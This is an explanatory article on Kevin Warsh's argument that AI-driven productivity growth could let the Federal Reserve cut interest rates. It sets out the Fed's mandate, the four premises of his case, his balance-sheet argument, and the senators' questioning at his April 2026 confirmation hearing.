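# Kevin Warsh's argument that AI productivity gains could allow lower interest rates

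## The Federal Reserve, interest rates and Warsh's nomination

Kevin Warsh chairs the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank. Before he took the job, he argued that artificial intelligence would make American workers more productive, that this would hold down inflation, and that the Fed could therefore cut interest rates. The Senate confirmed him in May 2026, and in September the Fed raised rates for the first time since 2023, according to Newsday's *Federal Reserve hikes key rate for 1st time in 3 years* (2026).

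Warsh's argument combines a forecast about technology with a claim about how a central bank should respond to it. That claim is hard to judge without knowing what the Fed is for and what an interest rate does.

### The Fed's goals and its committee

In 1977, Congress passed a law directing the Fed to promote "maximum employment, stable prices, and moderate long-term interest rates". Most people speak of a "dual mandate" and drop the third goal. The reason, according to the Federal Reserve's *Monetary Policy*, is that long-term rates tend to settle at moderate levels once prices are stable and people who want jobs can find them.

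The law leaves the Fed to decide what the two remaining goals mean in practice. Since 2012 it has defined stable prices as inflation of 2 percent a year in the personal consumption expenditures (PCE) price index, which tracks what consumers pay. Economists also watch "core" PCE inflation, which leaves out food and energy because those prices are volatile. The Fed sets no number for maximum employment. It describes the goal as the highest level of employment that the economy can sustain while prices stay stable, and officials infer that level from many indicators. The Fed faces no formal consequences for missing either goal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to U.S. Economy* (2026).

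The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) makes the Fed's interest rate decisions and meets about every six weeks. Its 12 voting members are the Fed's seven governors in Washington, the president of the New York Fed, and four of the other eleven regional bank presidents, who take turns voting. The presidents without a vote still attend and join the debate, so a full meeting has 19 policymakers. The chair has only one vote, so a chair with a new theory of inflation has to persuade at least six colleagues.

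Some members of the committee that Warsh was about to join dissented in March and April 2026. On 18 March the committee voted 11 to 1 to leave rates unchanged. Stephen Miran, a governor whom President Donald Trump had appointed, wanted a cut (Federal Reserve, 2026). At the next meeting, on 29 April, the committee held rates again, by 8 votes to 4. Miran again wanted a cut. The other three dissenters, all regional bank presidents, agreed with holding rates but objected to an "easing bias" in the committee's statement, meaning wording that suggested the next move was more likely to be a cut (Federal Reserve, 2026).

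### How a change in the policy rate reaches prices

The FOMC votes on a target range for the federal funds rate, or policy rate, which is the interest rate banks charge one another for overnight loans. The range is a quarter of a percentage point wide. The Fed keeps the rate inside it mainly by setting the interest it pays banks on their deposits at the Fed. A bank that can earn 3.6 percent at the Fed has little reason to lend to another bank for less.

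Almost nobody outside banking borrows at this rate, but other rates move with it. When the Fed cuts it, short-term business loans and floating-rate mortgages quickly get cheaper. Families buy more houses, cars and appliances on credit, and firms make investments that were not quite profitable before. Share prices tend to rise, which makes shareholders more willing to spend, and the dollar tends to fall, which helps exporters. Firms hire to meet the extra demand, and they raise prices once demand approaches the limit of what they can produce. A rate increase has the opposite effects, so it restrains inflation but reduces employment.

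Changes in the policy rate take time to affect jobs and prices, so the Fed has to set rates for the economy it expects and can act before the data change. In principle, the FOMC can therefore legitimately consider a forecast about AI, such as the one behind Warsh's argument.

The Fed also does not control long-term rates, including the rate on the typical American mortgage. These depend on what investors expect the policy rate and inflation to be over the coming years. If the Fed cut rates and investors thought the cut was a political favour, they might sell government bonds for fear of inflation, which would push mortgage rates up. Christopher Rugaber of the Associated Press raised this possibility on the day of Warsh's nomination, in *Trump predicts Kevin Warsh will 'go down as one of the GREAT Fed Chairmen'* (2026).

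The Fed has a second tool, its balance sheet. When the policy rate was near zero after the 2008 financial crisis and again in the pandemic, the Fed bought trillions of dollars of government and mortgage bonds to push down long-term rates directly, a practice known as quantitative easing. It still held about $6.7 trillion of assets in April 2026, according to *Kevin Warsh would be one of the wealthiest Fed chairs ever* (Pringle, 2026). Warsh has long wanted the Fed to shrink its holdings. Separately from his argument about AI, he contends that a smaller balance sheet would make room for a lower policy rate, since shrinking it tightens credit.

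### Productivity, potential output and the output gap

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which compiles the official figures, illustrates this with a fictional carpenter, Beth, who makes birdhouses. She finds a way to make each birdhouse with fewer cuts and reaches 500 a year, or 5 an hour. Then she buys a table saw and makes 8 an hour.

Both steps raise her labour productivity. The saw does so by adding capital, while the better method gets more output from the same labour and tools. Economists call the second kind of gain growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that does not come from more labour or capital. AI could raise output per hour either way, through heavy spending on machines or better ways of working.

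Potential output is the most an economy can produce without pushing inflation up. The Congressional Budget Office (2026), which prepares economic forecasts for Congress, defines it as "maximum sustainable output" and calls it an estimate. It has to be estimated because statisticians cannot observe how much an economy could have sustained. The output gap is actual output minus potential output, as a percentage of potential output.

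Suppose that Beth's workshop, before the table saw, were the whole economy, and that 100 hours a year were the most work it could keep up:

- At 5 birdhouses an hour, potential output is 500. Customers order 510. Beth can fill the orders by working 102 hours, but the output gap is now plus 2 percent. She is overstretched, and she finds that she can charge more.
- A better method lifts productivity by 4 percent, to 5.2 an hour. Potential output rises to 520. If customers still order 510, the gap is about minus 2 percent. Beth has hours to spare and no reason to raise her prices.

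In the second case, a central bank could lower interest rates and encourage more orders without much fear of inflation. This appeals to policymakers because closing a positive gap ordinarily means making people spend less, and some of them lose their jobs. Here the gap closes because supply rises. But this depends on orders staying at 510. If Beth's customers hear about her new method, expect to be richer and order 530, the gap returns to about plus 2 percent.

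### The economy in April 2026

When Warsh went before the Senate Banking Committee on 21 April 2026, the policy rate stood at 3.50 to 3.75 percent. The FOMC had cut it by a quarter point three times in the last four months of 2025, then stopped cutting. In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chair Powell's Press Conference* (2026) for 18 March, Jerome Powell, Warsh's predecessor, put this level at the high end of "neutral" or perhaps slightly above, but added that nobody knew for sure. A neutral rate neither stimulates the economy nor restrains it.

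The latest Bureau of Economic Analysis figures at the time of the hearing, for February, put PCE inflation at 2.8 percent and core PCE inflation at 3.0 percent. Inflation had by then been above the 2 percent target for five years, and prices had risen by nearly 25 percent over that time, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Kevin Warsh's Confirmation Hearing Revealed About the Future of the Fed* (2026). That record makes it riskier to cut rates early on the basis of a forecast, because the public has less confidence in a central bank that has missed its target for five years than in one that has met it.

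Tariffs explained part of the overshoot. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Effective Tariff Rates and Revenues* (2026) estimates that the average effective tariff on imports was 2.3 percent in January 2025 and 7.0 percent in April 2026, after a Supreme Court ruling on 20 February had struck down many of the new duties. Powell attributed between half and three-quarters of a percentage point of core inflation to tariffs. He expected this part to fade by itself because a tariff raises the price of a good once. The rise takes up to a year to feed into shop prices, then drops out of the yearly inflation rate.

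Powell's estimate, if accurate, still leaves core inflation at 2.25 to 2.5 percent. He also conceded that inflation in services other than housing had barely changed for a year, even though the labour market was putting no upward pressure on it. He called this frustrating and could not fully explain it.

The war with Iran then effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries nearly a fifth of the world's oil. Brent crude, the international benchmark, averaged $103 a barrel in March, according to US government estimates reported in Oil & Gas Journal's *EIA* (2026). US consumer energy prices rose 10.9 percent in March alone and pushed the consumer price index, an older and better-known measure than the PCE index, to 3.3 percent above its level a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026). The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Personal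 Income and Outlays, March 2026* (2026), published nine days after the hearing, showed that PCE inflation had jumped to 3.5 percent and core PCE inflation to 3.2 percent.

Central banks usually "look through" an oil shock, meaning they leave rates alone and wait for it to pass. Powell was wary of doing so this time. The practice is safe only while people keep expecting low inflation, and he worried that a pandemic, a round of tariffs and an oil shock in close succession might lead them to expect higher inflation.

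Employment, the other half of the Fed's mandate, gave no clear reason to cut rates either. Unemployment was 4.3 percent in March and had barely changed for months. Employers were adding few jobs, but Powell attributed much of that to a labour force that had almost stopped growing, with less immigration and fewer people looking for work. He described output growth as solid. The median FOMC projection in March was for a policy rate of 3.4 percent at the end of 2026, roughly one quarter-point cut, and Powell said even that depended on tariff inflation starting to fade. A small cut was therefore already a mainstream view on the committee before Warsh arrived, but the president wanted rates cut much further.

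### Kevin Warsh

Warsh, who turned 56 in the month of the hearing, trained as a lawyer, not an economist. He spent seven years at the investment bank Morgan Stanley and four as an economic aide in George W. Bush's White House, according to the Federal Reserve's *Kevin Warsh, Chairman* (2026). Bush made him a Fed governor in 2006, when he was 35, the youngest in the Fed's history. His Wall Street contacts proved useful in the 2008 financial crisis, and Ben Bernanke, then the Fed chair, later counted him among his closest advisers.

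He was also a "hawk", someone who would rather risk high interest rates than high inflation. In 2008, as the economy fell into a deep recession, Warsh warned that further rate cuts could spur inflation. The Fed cut rates to nearly zero anyway, and inflation stayed low for years. In *Squaring the accounts of Kevin Warsh*, the former *Wall Street Journal* reporter Hilsenrath (2025) points out that it averaged 1.5 percent over the 2010s, below the target. Warsh resigned in 2011, shortly after the Fed began a second round of bond purchases. He moved to the Hoover Institution, a conservative research centre at Stanford University, and to the investor Stanley Druckenmiller's family office, and became a persistent critic of the Fed.

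Warsh's best-known forecasting error was to expect inflation that did not come, so it was surprising when he began to argue publicly in 2025 that interest rates could be significantly lower. Trump was looking for a successor to Powell at the time.

Trump had said publicly that the policy rate should be as low as 1 percent, which few economists endorsed. With inflation near 3 percent, lenders would have lost about 2 percent a year in real terms at that rate. In December 2025 he wrote on social media, "Anyone who disagrees with me will never be the Fed chairman!" He announced Warsh's nomination on 30 January 2026. Asked that day whether Warsh had committed to cutting rates, Trump said no, and that it would probably be inappropriate to ask. But he added that Warsh "certainly wants to cut rates", according to Ryser's *Trump Says Expects Warsh To Cut Fed Rates*.

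Some economists were sceptical of Warsh's support for lower rates. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Picks a Reinvented Warsh to Lead the Federal Reserve* (2026) quotes Neil Dutta of Renaissance Macro Research as saying that Warsh's "newfound dovishness looks very suspicious". Michael Feroli of JPMorgan Chase expected Warsh to favour low rates at first but wondered whether it would last. Investors still thought he was more likely than not to guard against inflation in the end.

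Warsh presented the change as consistent with concern about inflation. In a January 2025 newspaper column quoted by Rugaber, he wrote that Trump's deregulation would be "disinflationary", meaning it would tend to lower the inflation rate, and that cuts in government spending would also help. If inflation is going to fall anyway, a hawk can support lower rates and still be a hawk. Warsh's argument about AI has the same structure, but it relies on AI, a much larger force than deregulation, to lower inflation.

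## Warsh's argument and its four premises

Warsh developed his argument during 2025 in a series of interviews and one newspaper column. He was calling for lower interest rates before he cited AI as a reason, and he usually based his case on the size of the Fed's bond holdings.

### What Warsh said in 2025

On 28 May 2025 Warsh recorded an interview with Peter Robinson for the Hoover Institution (2025). "I believe we are on the front end of a productivity boom," he said. The Congressional Budget Office was forecasting growth of 1.7 or 1.8 percent a year for the next decade, and Warsh expected more. He said an extra percentage point of growth a year would bring the government another $4.5 trillion in revenue, so he saw growth as the best way to deal with the national debt. AI came up only in passing, and he did not connect the productivity boom with interest rates. He said rates could fall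 if the Fed held fewer bonds.

On 17 July 2025, when the policy rate was 4.25 to 4.5 percent, Warsh told the business channel CNBC that AI could reduce costs in the long run and that he worried the Fed could not see this, according to the running notes in Newsquawk's *Kevin Warsh says he sees AI trends which could reduce costs* (2025). In the same interview, he called the Fed's "hesitancy to cut rates" a mark against it, KTIK (2025) reported. Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher* quotes another remark he made to CNBC that year, that AI would make "almost everything cost less".

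In *The Federal Reserve’s Broken Leadership* (2025), a column in the *Wall Street Journal* that November, Warsh listed four changes he wanted at the Fed. Two concerned bank regulation. The other two concerned inflation:

- The Fed should drop its forecast of "stagflation", a mix of weak growth and high inflation, because AI "will be a significant disinflationary force".
- It should give up the "dogma" that inflation comes from an economy growing too fast and workers earning too much. Inflation, he wrote, comes from a government that spends too much and prints too much.

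He called for lower rates in the November column, but he tied them to the bond holdings, not to AI. His sentence about AI, which journalists and economists have quoted ever since, was about the inflation forecast. A central bank that expects less inflation will usually set lower rates, but he did not make that connection explicitly in the column.

Warsh also claimed in the column that one more percentage point of productivity growth a year would double living standards within a generation. This is true only if growth is already fairly fast. At 2 percent a year, incomes take 35 years to double, and at 3 percent they take about 24. The extra point by itself would leave people about 28 percent richer after 25 years than they would otherwise be.

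A year earlier he had taken the opposite view of rate cuts. When the Fed cut rates by half a point in September 2024, he told CNBC that he was "puzzled" and accused the Fed of "lurching". Employ America, a policy research group, compares those remarks with the column. Before the 2024 cut, the policy rate was 5.3 percent and core PCE inflation was 2.7 percent. By November 2025 the rate was down to 3.9 percent, and Warsh was complaining that inflation was 40 percent above the Fed's 2 percent target, which puts it at 2.8 percent. Since rates were already much lower and inflation was no better, past inflation cannot explain why he now wanted cuts. A new forecast could explain it, and so could the president's search for a Fed chair who favoured low rates.

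Warsh gave the fullest version of his AI argument on 4 December 2025, in an interview with Sadi Khan, chief executive of the financial technology company Aven. He called AI "the most productivity-enhancing wave of our lifetimes, past, present, and future", as GlobeSt reported. He also said that it could prove "structurally disinflationary", as the internet had been, according to *Trump’s Fed chair pick argues there’s one key reason to lower rates* (2026). "Structurally" suggests a lasting change in how the economy works rather than a one-off fall in some prices. He added that central bankers would have to decide what to do about AI before they could rely on the statistics for guidance.

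### The four premises

Put together, these statements amount to an argument with four premises:

1. AI will raise productivity growth substantially and soon.
2. Faster productivity growth lowers inflation, even after the extra demand that AI creates.
3. The right policy rate is then lower.
4. The Fed should act before the data confirm the productivity gains.

The conclusion is that the Fed should cut interest rates now, on the strength of a forecast.

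**AI will raise productivity growth substantially and soon.** Warsh spoke in rough terms of an economy whose potential output might be growing by 3 percent a year instead of 2. The analyst Derek Tang collected these remarks, and Hetzel (2026) reproduces them in *Reforming the Federal Reserve*. If potential output grew by 3 percent a year while the Fed still assumed 2, after five years it would be about 5 percent higher than the Fed believed, and the Fed might raise rates to cool an economy that was not overheating.

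Warsh was less definite about the timing. "Inside of a year", he told Khan, the best companies would do "unimaginable" things and "pick up margins and market share", but it would "probably be a while" before the gains spread, according to Market Realist's *Trump's Fed chair pick says AI can help reduce interest rates* (2026). This is a problem for the rest of his argument. Inflation is an average over the whole economy, so gains at a few leading companies do little to lower it. A company that picks up margins is also keeping its savings as profit, at least for a time, instead of passing them on to customers.

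**Faster productivity growth lowers inflation.** At first sight this clashes with Warsh's view that inflation comes from government spending and money printing. If growth does not cause inflation, why would a technology that speeds up growth reduce it? Warsh studied under Milton Friedman, the economist best known for tying inflation to the supply of money, and Friedman's framework offers a way to reconcile the two. It starts from an identity:

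money × velocity = price level × output

Velocity is the number of times a year that the average dollar changes hands, so the left side is total spending. Inflation is roughly the growth rate of spending minus the growth rate of output. If spending grows by 5 percent and output by 2 percent, prices rise by about 3 percent. If AI lifts output growth to 3 percent and spending still grows by 5 percent, inflation falls to 2 percent.

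This result depends on spending growth staying at 5 percent. The AI investment boom adds to spending, and so would a cut in interest rates. If the two together raised spending growth to 6 percent, inflation would return to 3 percent. Warsh's argument therefore needs the condition about extra demand, but he did not address it in the column, where he counted new investment in data centres among the economy's strengths without discussing its possible effect on prices.

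**The right policy rate is then lower.** The simplest argument for this step starts from the interest rate after inflation, which is the rate that matters to borrowers. With a policy rate of 3.6 percent and inflation of 2.8 percent, the after-inflation rate is 0.8 percent. If AI brought inflation down to 2 percent and the Fed left its policy rate unchanged, the after-inflation rate would double to 1.6 percent. The Fed would have to cut by 0.8 percentage points just to avoid tightening.

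Warsh's argument assumes that the neutral rate stays where it is. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, expects AI to push it up, according to Mena and Towfighi in *Trump’s Fed pick says AI could push down interest rates soon*. If he is right, there would be less room for a cut, or none.

**The Fed should act before the data confirm the productivity gains.** Warsh told Khan that the economy could already be growing faster before productivity statistics showed it, and that anecdotes from companies would shift first. He said policymakers were "going to have to make a bet". In the remarks that Tang collected, he warned that a "backward looking" policymaker who waited for proof was "going to be late easing", and that the Fed should not rely on the government's statistical agencies. Waiting does carry a risk, because rate changes work with a delay. But Warsh went further than the Fed's ordinary use of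 forecasts by wanting it to trust a forecast that the official figures did not yet support.

Jai Kedia of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, separates two questions that the argument conflates: whether, when and by how much AI will raise productivity, and how the Fed should respond if it does. Even if Warsh is right about the technology, he could be wrong about interest rates. Kedia (2026), in *Kevin Warsh Is Right About Fed Reform*, calls Warsh's position "a forecast dressed as a framework" and objects that Warsh admits little uncertainty about the forecast.

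### Cutting rates and not raising them

Warsh's statements support two recommendations. The stronger one is that the Fed should cut rates now because AI will bring inflation down. The weaker one is that the Fed should not raise rates merely because the economy is growing fast.

Suppose the economy is growing by 3 percent a year and the Fed believes potential output is growing by 2 percent. Officials will think the output gap is widening by a percentage point a year, and they will want to raise rates before inflation picks up. If AI has raised potential growth to 3 percent, the gap is not widening and the increase would be a mistake. This weak version of the argument is a good reason to leave rates alone, but not to cut them. A cut would be justified only if demand fell behind what the economy can produce, or if inflation were heading below target for some other reason.

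Warsh's historical example supports only the weak version. He told Khan that Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Fed during the internet boom of the 1990s, had relied on anecdotes and "rather esoteric data" to conclude that "we weren't in a position where we needed to raise rates". Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Fed, pointed out the difference in February 2026, telling reporters that the argument in the 1990s "wasn't 'should we cut rates because productivity growth is high?'", according to Yung's *AI Boom Complicates Fed's Path To Lower Rates*. Warsh's attack on the "dogma" about growth and wages also fits the weak version best, because a Fed that stopped treating fast growth as a danger would raise rates less often but would not necessarily cut them.

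Warsh's warning about being "late easing" belongs to the strong version, since easing means cutting. So does his complaint in July about the Fed's hesitancy, though he had several reasons for it besides AI. Investors took him to mean the strong version. According to Hetzel, Stephen Stanley, an economist at the bank Santander, wrote that they were convinced Warsh would press for "aggressive rate cuts" whatever the data showed.

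Warsh was vaguer than that. He told Khan that the decision would become central for the Fed "over the next couple of years", which is not a demand for a cut at the next meeting. In October 2025 he told Nicolaci da Costa, in *Warsh Wants Fed Out Of U.S. Treasury's Business*, that rates should be lower, but that the exact amount mattered less than a wholesale change in how the Fed made and explained its decisions. He could therefore adopt the weak version later without contradicting himself outright.

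### Who endorsed the AI argument

The most prominent supporter was Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary. "It's clear that we are at the nascent stages of a productivity boom," he told CNBC in early 2026, comparing it to the 1990s. He recommended Bob Woodward's biography of Greenspan to anyone who wanted to understand how the Fed had once let the economy "run hot", according to Cryptopolitan's *Kevin Warsh says AI productivity could justify Fed rate cuts* (2026). Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council and a rival candidate for Fed chair, also spoke of a productivity boom. Both men worked for a president who wanted rates near 1 percent, so their support is weak evidence of how persuasive the argument was to anyone without that incentive. In Bessent's example, as in Warsh's, the Fed held off raising rates.

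Several Fed officials accepted part of the first premise. Powell and two governors, Christopher Waller and Lisa Cook, thought AI could raise productivity significantly. But this view did not commit them to a rate cut. Barr, who expected AI to have "a transformative effect on the economy", said in February 2026 that it was "unlikely to be a reason for lowering policy rates".

### The balance-sheet argument

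Warsh's other argument for lower rates doesn't depend on AI raising productivity. He told Robinson that the Fed has two instruments, so it could shrink its bond holdings and cut the policy rate to compensate, leaving credit about as tight as before. Yiming Ma, a finance professor at Columbia University, accepts the basic logic. She told Pringle (2026), in *It’s crunch time for Kevin Warsh*, that with a smaller balance sheet "one can afford a lower interest rate", but that the size of the effect is hard to estimate.

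In the summer of 2025, Warsh said Fed officials had estimated after 2008 that each $1 trillion of bond purchases was equivalent to about half a percentage point of rate cuts, according to Fox Business' *Former Fed governor says Trump is right to be frustrated*. If the rule works equally well in reverse, shrinking the Fed's holdings by $2 trillion would make room for a cut of one percentage point. From the April 2026 level, that would take the policy rate to between 2.5 and 2.75 percent. Reaching Trump's 1 percent this way would require shrinking the holdings by more than $5 trillion, most of what the Fed then held. Warsh also accepted that the Fed could not shrink its holdings overnight, so the argument does not support large immediate cuts.

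He prefers this mix partly because, he argues, bond purchases mostly help Wall Street by raising the price of financial assets, while a lower policy rate helps households and smaller businesses. He also wants a new agreement between the Fed and the Treasury, modelled on the 1951 accord, which freed the Fed from holding down the government's borrowing costs. Under the new agreement, the Fed would manage interest rates and the Treasury would manage the government's finances.

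Warsh sometimes made a stronger claim, that the large balance sheet was itself keeping inflation above target. This is hard to reconcile with the 2010s, when inflation averaged below target although the Fed's holdings grew from just under $1 trillion before the financial crisis to about $4 trillion after the third round of purchases.

The main objection to the balance-sheet argument is that if buying bonds lowers long-term rates, shrinking the Fed's holdings should raise them. Analysts cited in Bloomingbit's *AI boom could enable rate cuts* warned that cutting the policy rate at the same time could leave Americans with more expensive mortgages. Small firms with floating-rate loans would gain, but first-time home buyers could lose. Yet Warsh had named the housing market as one of his reasons for wanting lower rates. He had also complained that mortgage rates rose by a full point after the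 Fed began cutting in September 2024, and he blamed that rise on the Fed's lost credibility. Investors might accept lower long-term rates even as the Fed shed bonds, but only if they already trusted a reformed Fed to control inflation.

Another problem, the economist Roubini argues in *Kevin Warsh Is in for a Rude Awakening*, is that if the Fed held fewer long-term bonds, the Treasury would have to shift even more of its borrowing from long-term to short-term debt to keep long-term rates down. The Treasury would then be doing part of the Fed's job, and the accord would blur the division between the two institutions that Warsh wants it to restore.

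## The Senate hearing of 21 April 2026

On 21 April 2026 the Senate Banking Committee, which examines Fed nominees before the full Senate votes, questioned Warsh under oath about his AI argument. Each senator had about five minutes for both questions and answers, and some exchanges ended just as they reached the point in dispute.

In his prepared text, *Opening Statement by Kevin Warsh* (2026), Warsh wrote that "America's economic growth potential is rising", but he did not mention AI, productivity or rate cuts. The full transcript in Rev's *Warsh Confirmation Hearing* shows that the senators raised AI instead. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, listed it among the subjects he hoped colleagues would pursue, and observed that output might rise while employment stayed flat.

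### Van Hollen: would a cut to 1 percent raise prices?

Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, began by reading out Ben Bernanke's textbook account of how a central bank uses interest rates. Warsh agreed in general, but said "the supply side of the economy is changing dramatically". He thought the economy's potential was growing quite quickly, which made the choice difficult.

Van Hollen then turned to President Trump's demand for a policy rate of 1 percent or lower by the end of 2026. He asked whether a central bank's cut from 3.5 percent to 1 percent would typically push prices up in an economy with decent growth and no recession.

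Warsh did not answer yes or no. He first said he did not believe in forward guidance, the practice of telling the public in advance where rates are likely to go. Van Hollen replied that he was asking how Warsh thought about the problem, not what he would decide. Warsh then said the Fed also had its balance sheet, and he found it hard to isolate one tool from the other. Van Hollen cited a *Financial Times* report that economists rejected the link between AI and rate cuts, and called it "implausible" that AI could raise productivity enough by the end of the year to keep such a cut from raising prices. Warsh answered that a rate decision takes six, nine or twelve months to reach the real economy, so policy is difficult to judge by its immediate result.

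The first answer does not address the question, since explaining what a rate cut does is not a commitment to make one. The second has some merit because Warsh plans to pair lower rates with a smaller balance sheet, but he accepted that the Fed could shrink its holdings only slowly, so it could not offset so large a cut within the year. The point about delays helps him a little. If a cut made in late 2026 affects prices only in 2027, AI has more time to raise supply, but the Fed would have to know in 2026 how much AI would raise supply in 2027.

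Warsh could have conceded that a rate cut adds to demand without damaging his argument, because he only needed to claim that AI would add more to supply. "Yes, other things being equal" would have been an ordinary answer for an economist, but an awkward one to give about the president's preferred interest rate.

### Kennedy: "Do you really believe that right now?"

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, spoke next and spent most of his time on friendly questions. Near the end he said he had been hearing Warsh argue for months that AI has made labour so productive that companies don't have to raise prices, so inflation isn't a problem and rates can be cut. He asked Warsh, "Do you really believe that right now?"

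"No, that is not how I would characterize the story on AI," Warsh said.

"But you've said what I just said, haven't you?" Kennedy replied. Warsh started to say that this was the most disruptive moment in modern economic history and that AI would have a big effect. Kennedy was running out of time, so he cut Warsh off. He said he worried that much of the talk about AI and productivity was "a bunch of hype by people who want to sell stock".

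Kennedy's summary put the productivity gains in the present, while Warsh had mostly described them as still to come, so Warsh could honestly answer "no" without retracting his own argument. But he had told Sadi Khan in December that the economy might already be growing faster than the statistics showed, and the rest of Kennedy's summary fairly described how faster productivity growth was supposed to lead to lower rates. Warsh did not get a chance to say which step he rejected.

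Kennedy's remark about hype is damaging to Warsh's argument because Warsh wanted the Fed to pay attention to what companies report before official figures catch up. Some of the companies with the most to report about AI also sell it or use it to promote their shares, which gives them a reason to exaggerate its benefits.

### Cortez Masto: how long would families have to wait?

Catherine Cortez Masto, a Nevada Democrat, asked Warsh whether he agreed with some Fed officials that tariffs explained why core inflation was still a full percentage point above target. He said he did not. This was a surprising answer from someone who wanted lower rates, because Powell's view that tariff inflation would fade by itself is a simpler reason to expect lower inflation than any argument about AI.

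Warsh preferred to question the data. He said he looked at trimmed averages, which leave out the largest price rises and falls before averaging the rest. By these measures, he said, inflation was still too high, but the trend was "quite favorable". He also wanted the Fed to work with the government and private firms on a survey of a billion prices. Trimming might be a poor way to detect the effect he was predicting, because if AI at first makes a few products much cheaper, a trimmed average would leave out those price falls.

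Cortez Masto told him she hoped he was right, but said people were suffering from high costs now and she did not know how long his theory would take "to gain traction" or to benefit them. She did not mention AI, and seems to have meant his whole approach to inflation. She then asked why anyone should trust his theory when he had been wrong before the 2008 crisis. In 2007 he had said he saw no immediate systemic risk among the big banks. Warsh used his remaining time to defend his record on housing finance and did not answer her question about families.

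Warsh came closer to an answer a few minutes later, in reply to Bill Hagerty, a Tennessee Republican who had not asked about AI. He said AI was reaching "something like escape velocity" and could "over time" make the Fed's job on inflation easier, though it also raised a question about employment. He then told Tina Smith, a Minnesota Democrat, that the economy was close to full employment. With inflation above target and little unused labour, the economy had no obvious need for a rate cut then. The AI case for a cut therefore depended on future gains, and Warsh did not say when they would come.

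### Blunt Rochester: what if the gains do not come?

An hour after Kennedy's exchange with Warsh, Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Democrat and former labour secretary of Delaware, said she was "in the camp with Senator Kennedy". She quoted Warsh's December interview back to him, including his remark that central bankers have to make a bet, and objected that nobody yet had the data to understand what AI was doing. She asked what would happen to policy if the productivity surge did not materialise.

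Warsh said that the Fed needed better data and should study the possible productivity gains more closely. He said he did not claim perfect knowledge but had "an intuition". Blunt Rochester asked how much of his view on interest rates depended on the gains showing up quickly.

In reply, Warsh addressed the demand that AI creates, which he had left out of his November column. He guessed that spending on data centres and the like would increase demand by "a few tenths of 1%", but said the effect on potential output "could be considerably bigger". He added, "We don't know that. We can't bank on that."

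These numbers support his argument only if the two effects happen at the same time. If AI investment adds 0.3 percent to demand and AI eventually adds 1 percent a year to potential output, the figure Warsh used in 2025, then supply grows by more than demand once both are under way, and inflation should ease. But companies have to build data centres before anyone can use them. In a year when construction adds 0.3 percent to demand and AI adds nothing yet to supply, the output gap rises by 0.3 percentage points and inflation rises slightly. Warsh's estimate also covers only investment, leaving out the extra spending by shareholders whom AI has made richer and the extra borrowing that a rate cut would encourage.

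Warsh had become less certain about the size of the gains, moving from "make a bet" to "we can't bank on that". He told another senator, the Republican Cynthia Lummis, that "we don't know the state of AI". But he had not given up the idea of acting early. He told Blunt Rochester that because rate changes work with a delay, policymakers have to make "informed judgments", and if they are wrong they have to "call the flag" on themselves and correct those judgments.

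A mistaken rate cut could be harder to correct than this suggests. Earlier in the hearing, while criticising the Fed's record since 2021, Warsh had told Scott that once inflation takes hold it is "more expensive and harder to bring it down". The same would be true of inflation that followed a mistaken cut.

Blunt Rochester ended by warning, "What I don't want to see is us use AI as an excuse for ..." She evidently meant an excuse for not making good policy.

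### Two misattributed quotations

Some news reports attributed Blunt Rochester's words to Warsh. In a story by the Indian news agency ANI, which LatestLY published as *AI could boost growth but Fed needs better data first*, Warsh tells senators that AI could be the "most productivity enhancing wave of our lifetimes" and warns against using AI as an "excuse". New Kerala's *AI could boost growth, but Fed needs better data first* also attributes both quotations to him.

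Warsh used the first phrase in the December interview, not at the hearing, where Blunt Rochester read it out. The second mistake is worse because the warning was hers and was aimed at Warsh. Together, the errors make Warsh appear to promote the AI argument and caution against it in the same testimony. The ANI story also attributes to Warsh her position that the Fed should resist policy bets on AI, although he had said in December that policymakers would have to make such a bet.

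ANI made the same kind of mistake with Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican. It was Moreno who said that the interest rate tool helps working Americans much more than the balance sheet does, and that Americans were better off than three years earlier. Warsh agreed with the first statement but replied to the second only that inflation was improving and that there was "more work to do".

### The written answers

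Senators could submit more questions in writing until noon the next day. The Senate Banking Committee's *Questions for The Honorable Kevin Warsh* contains Warsh's replies to eight Democrats, in which he said less about AI than he had at the hearing.

Blunt Rochester asked Warsh what threshold he would set before letting expected productivity gains influence a rate decision, how he would distinguish gains that had happened from gains he anticipated, and which indicators would show that he had been wrong. To the first two questions, Warsh replied that measurements of productivity "are often lagging and inaccurate" and that he looked forward to working with colleagues to evaluate them better. To the third, he wrote that status quo practices are harmful when the world is changing fast.

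His complaint about the data is reasonable, but it doesn't answer her. If the official figures are too slow and unreliable to confirm his forecast, they can't refute it either, so he needed some other test, which he did not offer.

Warren asked how much more families would pay if the Fed cut rates in the hope of an AI boom that never came. Warsh gave the same written reply to this and five other questions. He wrote that "America's economic potential is accelerating" and that he would assess inflation and the labour market using the best available data. At the hearing, he had said "we don't know that" about AI's effect on potential output. Warren also asked about the risk to lenders if the data centre boom collapsed, and Warsh promised only that the Fed would do its part to limit financial risks.

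Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, disclosed in his questions that Warsh had privately called AI's economic impact the most significant challenge facing the Fed in the years ahead. Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat, asked in what circumstances Warsh would vote to raise rates. Warsh declined to say, again because he opposed forward guidance.

On 28 April, Warren, Reed and colleagues (2026) wrote to Warsh that many of his answers were unclear or incomplete. They asked for new answers by 9:30 a.m. on 29 April, the day of the committee's scheduled vote.

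### How bipartisan the doubts were

Blunt Rochester, a Democrat, shared Kennedy's scepticism about the AI argument, but no other Republican expressed it. Moreno, by contrast, worried that some colleagues doubted AI's progress or underestimated its speed, and said it was "happening insanely fast". He feared a shock to employment, especially in entry-level office jobs. Warsh agreed with him about the pace, and said he was more certain that AI would raise output than about when it would affect the labour market.

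Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, asked how the Fed would prepare for AI models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which can find weaknesses in banks' computer systems. Warsh said the Fed had to be "on the front end of it". FedScoop's *Fed needs to be proactive on cyber risks from AI models* (2026) focused on this answer in its coverage of the hearing.

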